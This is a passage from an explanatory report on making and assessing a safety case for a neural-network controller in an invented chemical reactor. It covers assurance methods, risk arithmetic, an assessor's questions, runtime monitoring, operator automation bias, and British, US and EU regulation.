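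In Stage 6, the developers put the network into the real system, list what they assumed about the hardware, software and surroundings, and check each assumption. In the car, a smaller software library stores the network's numbers less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification on the car's own computer. The developers also have to explain in the argument how people will notice when an assumption stops being true.

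AMLAS fits the reactor imperfectly because it is mainly for supervised learning, where each training example comes with a correct answer, or label. Paterson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needs an extension. The reactor's data has no labels to check, so the reward and the simulator would need their own requirements and reviews instead. One team has applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Stages 1 and 2, in which doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what unsafe treatment was, were the hardest.

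The method specifies what to argue but not how much evidence is enough. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to define precise measures for a network's safety requirements and how to justify the requirements on its data. Case studies in medicine, cars and wildfire detection show that teams can follow the method, but not yet that it makes systems safer.

### The top of the reactor's case

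AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the reactor also needs a wider safety case. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, used practice cases in its sandbox project with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system initially meets them, and it will continue to meet them in the future.

Suppose the owner lets the controller set the cooling below 362.5 K, where the programmed override takes over, and has improved the trip until it fails on only 1 demand in 1,000. With ten demands a year, the protection-layer calculation gives

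10 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 runaways per year

which just meets the target of one per 100,000 years. The top of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | How much rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **1. The requirements are sufficiently defined** | | |
| 1a. The hazard list has no serious gaps | Hazard studies, accident records | Nearly all of it |
| 1b. The reaction heats the tank by at most 1 K per step | Ten years of plant records, laboratory chemistry | Some, because the records cover only the feeds the plant has bought |
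| **2. The reactor meets them at start-up** | | |
| 2a. A working override keeps the tank at or below 365 K | Proof | None, if 1b holds, the jacket is clean and the thermometer is accurate |
| 2b. The override, trip and relief system fail on 1 demand in 10, 1,000 and 100 | Test records, suppliers' data | A little |
| 2c. They fail independently | Inspection for shared sensors, power and software | Most of it |
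| 2d. The controller makes at most ten demands a year | Proof and simulation, later clean running | Most of it for about four months |
| **3. All this stays true** | Monitoring, maintenance and change records | Some, because people have to follow the procedures |

An error in claim 2d has a limited effect. If the controller makes twenty demands a year instead of ten, runaways become twice as frequent. An error in 2c is worse, because an occasional fault that the trip shares with the relief system can make runaways about eleven times as frequent. The calculation leaves out unreacted feed, which belongs under 1a. An assessor with only one day should therefore spend little of it on the network.

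British law also requires owners to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so meeting a target is not enough. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, illustrates this with an AI whose outputs all lie in a safe range. A random number generator could also meet that condition, so the owner still has to show that the AI is worth having.

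That is awkward for the reactor's owner, because the old controller makes only 0.1 demands a year. With the improved trip and no override, it would let the reactor run away once in a million years, ten times less often than the learned controller. The owner therefore has to justify the learned controller by the cost of giving it up. If a runaway would do £100 million of damage, counting injuries and deaths, the extra risk comes to about £900 a year. An assessor who weights safety ten times as heavily as money would want savings above £9,000 a year. A controller that saves steam could easily save more than that, but the owner should show the calculation and defend the £100 million figure.

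### An assessor's questions

A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

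An assessor should therefore look for reasons to refuse. The order below begins with questions that need no knowledge of neural networks, and a bad answer to any of them is enough to stop:

1. *What can the controller move, and what can it reach over the network?* Stop if it can change trip settings or alarm limits, or if nobody has drawn the connections.
2. *What happens if it always chooses the worst possible setting?* Stop if the answer is "it would never do that".
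3. *What do the controller, the override and the trip have in common?* Stop at a shared thermometer that nobody has included in the calculation.
4. *Who looked for hazards?* Stop if no process chemist took part, or if the developers searched alone.
5. *What exactly does the proof assume, and which network file is it about?* Stop if the maximum heating comes only from the training data, or if the file in the plant is a different one.
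6. *Who kept the verification data?* Stop if the developers retrained the network after it failed and then tested it again on the same data.
7. *How many demands a year do you expect?* Stop if the answer is a percentage accuracy.
8. *May I see the training records?* Stop if the supplier keeps them secret and the owner has nothing to put in their place. ONR expects owners to understand how bought-in AI can fail, and they stay legally accountable for it.
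9. *What would make you switch the controller off, and when did you last practise?* Stop if the plan is that the operators will notice.

Some of these bad answers are easy to fix. For example, the owner can resolve question 3 in a week by adding a second thermometer. A bad answer to question 2 is harder to fix, because an owner who can't answer it has based the safety case on the network behaving well.

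### Watching the assumptions

Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring after start-up. Online monitoring checks the component against its requirements while it runs. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements are still the right ones. A system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer needed offline monitoring because its use in clinics revealed a hazard that the original analysis had not included.

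Adelard classifies online monitors by what they check. An environment monitor checks that the inputs are in the approved range, a behaviour monitor checks the outputs, and a health monitor checks the network's internal state, for example through a confidence score. Adelard advises against relying on confidence scores, because they usually come from the network itself or from similar training. It is also doubtful about monitors designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because they depend on the same data as the controller.

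That warning applies mainly to images. The reactor's operating envelope consists of a few physical quantities that a short conventional program can check. Suppose Flat is running at 360 K and heating rises from 0.5 to 0.7 K per step. The tank then takes about two minutes to reach the override. If each temperature reading can be wrong by 0.1 K, an estimate of heating from one step can be wrong by 0.2 K, enough to hide the change. Averaging over a minute reduces the error to about 0.03 K, so the monitor can warn the operators while Flat still has control.

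A monitor must also raise few false alarms. If it takes about 9,000 readings a day and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, operators will get about nine false alarms a day and will soon learn to ignore the monitor.

A plant can change while every reading stays within range, so checking limits is not enough. Suppose heating above 0.5 K per step rises from ten hours a year to a hundred, with no limit exceeded. If the controller tends to fail in those hours, demands would become ten times as frequent. Adelard therefore wants the definition of the operating environment to include how often each condition occurs. For the reactor, a monthly count of hours with strong heating would be enough.

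### Retraining and other changes

If a controller keeps learning after start-up, its network soon differs from the one the assessor approved. Adelard thinks that showing every possible change to be safe is infeasible in most cases, and would allow such controllers only where the plant can tolerate anything they might do. The reactor's owner should freeze the network and collect new data without training the network on it.

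The developers can still retrain the controller offline, but that produces a new controller. Adelard points out that even presenting the same training data in a different order can change the result significantly, and expects nearly any change to the training to require complete revalidation. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and asks for an impact assessment in proportion to the change. The two positions are compatible if Adelard's applies to the network and ONR's to the plant around it. For example, a new thermometer of the same type might need an afternoon of checks, while a new feed supplier affects claim 1b and therefore the override's proof.

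For a retrained network, the reactor's staff could repeat the proof overnight, since it is mostly automated. They would then run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one, compare the two wherever their settings differ, and start a new count of clean hours. They should also keep the old file so that they can return to a network with an operating record if the new version performs badly.

### When to take the controller out

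The owner should fix the conditions for withdrawal before start-up. Once the controller is saving money, everyone will find reasons to wait another week. Each condition below corresponds to a claim in the case:

| Sign | Claim in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Heating above 1 K per step, even once | 1b and 2a | Stop the feed, then lower the override's threshold and redo the proof |
| A jacket that delivers 80% to 100% of its setting | 2a | Set the override at 362 K and plan a cleaning |
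| A jacket that delivers less than 80% | 2a and 2d | Withdraw the controller and clean the jacket |
| Two thermometers more than 1 K apart | Every claim about temperature | Use the hotter reading and withdraw the controller |
| A fifth demand in the first year | 2d | Withdraw the controller and investigate |
| A network file with the wrong fingerprint | All evidence about the network | Refuse to load it |

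For the case in the first row, withdrawing the controller would not be enough. The override relies on the same assumption about heating, so the conventional rule would also be too slow.

The limit of five demands comes from the same statistics as the 3/t rule. Four demands in a year give a 95% upper limit of about 9.2 a year, which still supports a claim of ten a year, but five give about 10.5, which is too high. The early months allow fewer demands, because a single one extends the running time needed to support the claim from four months to nearly six.

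The rule that takes over also has to work when it is needed. Staff can test it by deliberately switching to it at an ordinary temperature, say once a month, and checking that the tank behaves as the proof predicts.

### The operator as backup

Safety cases often name a person as the last safeguard. Suppose the trip fails while the reactor is at full heating with the cooling off. To prevent a runaway, the operator must start raising the cooling before the tank reaches 378.5 K, because the temperature rises another 1.5 K while the valve opens. From 370 K, that leaves 85 seconds. An operator who takes 20 seconds to notice the alarm, a minute to work out what is happening and 10 seconds to act is five seconds too late, and the tank peaks above 380 K. British nuclear practice has long been to design plants so that safety doesn't depend on anyone acting in the first half hour of a fault. By that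 standard, the reactor's safety case can't count on the operator to handle fast failures.

Operators are more useful against slow problems, such as a jacket that fouls over several weeks. But people who work with reliable automation get worse at noticing its mistakes. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow the machine against other evidence or miss what it fails to report. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students who had the aid missed the event 41% of the time, against 3% for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

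Students have less at stake and less training than plant operators, but experiments with professional pilots have found similar errors. A good record may even make people worse at noticing failures. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people monitoring an automated system of constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while people whose system varied in reliability caught about four-fifths. Operators of a controller that has run for four years without trouble, like the one at the Yokkaichi chemical plant, see very little variation in its reliability.

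The operators' skill also fades. In a 1983 paper that drew on process plants, Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, for which they no longer get any practice. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in medicine. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

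Adelard concludes that operators should in a sense be able to do the AI's task themselves, and warns against adding a person mainly to take the blame. For the reactor, the obvious remedy is to have operators practise running the plant by conventional means, for example one day in thirty. If the learned controller adds 2% to output, this reduces average output by less than 0.1%. Trainers can also insert false readings in a simulator and record how many the operators catch. If the safety case claims any risk reduction from the operators, the figure should come from such drills.

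### What the nuclear regulators have tried

Regulators have mostly practised assessing AI that monitors and sorts, and not yet AI that controls. For its sandbox, ONR brought together more than 20 people from ten organisations to work on four industrial examples, which it grouped into two use cases.

In the first, a network inspects X-ray images of welds for defects. A qualified radiographer then reviews every image with a serious defect and only a sample of those the network has cleared. The target is the industry's existing standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. Finding 29 defects out of 29 is enough to show that, because a network with exactly a 90% chance would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Good manufacturing makes defects rare, so collecting even a modest number of examples for training and testing takes effort. ONR estimates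 a benefit of around £20 million for a typical new power station.

The second concerns nuclear waste. One network would use video of falling drops of sludge to estimate how runny the sludge is, and advise an operator how far to fill a container. Another picks out particular items for separate disposal, and a conventional radiation detector checks each one. This network currently detects about 80% of those items, while the manual process it would replace sends nothing to the wrong place.

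ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with British regulation. That is encouraging for weld inspection but is little evidence about a reactor controller, because each of these networks does a single task learned from labelled examples, and people or detectors can check its results before anything irreversible happens. ONR also noted that in some of the cases the AI played no significant role in the overall operation. The most transferable idea is to begin with strict controls and relax them only as operating experience shows they are unnecessary.

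About 30 regulators, operators and suppliers met in Toronto in October 2025 for the RegLab project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They worked through a mock safety case for an AI that monitors live data from a power station for anomalies. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes the most difficult version, in which the operator uses the AI's results to justify running closer to the plant's limits. The invented reactor's controller similarly runs closer to the limits when it holds the tank at a higher temperature to increase output.

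The participants responded by insisting on diverse and redundant barriers. They also suggested tight boundaries to keep the AI within its training conditions, and physics models or fixed rules to check its output. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* also records their conclusion that an AI's explanations of its output are not enough where safety depends heavily on the AI. This agrees with the human-factors evidence, since a plausible explanation could make an operator more willing to accept a wrong answer.

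In the United States, NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient to accommodate AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 71 of the guides, about one in seven, have potential gaps. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) sorts the gaps into eight categories. One is "implied manual actions", where a guide was written on the assumption that a person will do something, and it is unclear what applies if software does it instead. Others concern periodic testing and monitoring, software for critical uses, and training. NRC's summary of a public workshop recommends new guides on data quality, testing and fail-safe design. People looking for these documents may come across the term "super intelligence", which NRC has been substituting for "artificial intelligence" on its website, with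 the same meaning, since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

"Generally sufficient" means that the rules can be applied to AI, even if an applicant couldn't satisfy them. Adelard told ONR that nobody can currently show AI components to be as reliable as conventional ones. This is compatible with the rules being sufficient, because a rule that requires evidence of reliability doesn't need to be rewritten when the evidence is missing.

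### Pressure on the reviewers

A safety case protects people only if the assessor has the time and independence to reject it. In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that the AI boom is eroding both. They say governments and companies cite the electricity needs of data centres and a race with China to justify weaker nuclear regulation. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its basic approach to radiation limits. Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using language models to write licensing documents. Much of the value of such a document comes from producing it, because engineers find their own mistakes as they work.

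The last objection has become more pressing. In April 2026 Nuclear News reported that the US Department of Energy had completed a demonstration in which an AI tool generated a chapter of a licence application. A fluent chapter about a hazard that nobody has studied would be worse than a blank one, because an assessor would be more likely to overlook the missing analysis.

Their criticism applies less well to the sandboxes. ONR openly aims to speed up the use of AI, but its sandbox doesn't approve anything, and a separate team will judge any real application. Delay also has risks, since automated waste sorting could reduce workers' exposure to radiation. A deadline set before anyone has seen the application is more worrying. If the evidence for a learned controller needs three years of operation, no reviewer can produce it in 18 months, and the regulator will have to refuse the application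 or accept judgement in place of the evidence.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This could include a learned safety system for a power grid. Chemical plants are not on the list, so AI in the invented reactor would not count as high-risk unless another part of the Act applied.

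Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and design for human oversight. Under the article on oversight, the people overseeing a system must be aware of automation bias. Companies that use these systems must monitor them, stop using them if they become dangerous, and assign competent people to supervise them.

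Much of this resembles the contents of a safety case, but for critical infrastructure the provider generally assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. The Act is also more permissive than Adelard about learning after start-up. A system that changes as it learns does not need a new assessment if the provider set out those planned changes in the first one.

These duties were set to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, grid and water companies have to rely on existing safety law, which mostly predates learned controllers.

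The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is stricter but narrower. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Manufacturers must get these approved by an independent body. This would typically apply to a learned emergency stop for a compressor, but not to the reactor's controller, which has no safety function. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a network that learned its behaviour in training but was frozen before delivery. Flat was frozen too, yet a manufacturer who reads the term narrowly could avoid the independent check for such a network.
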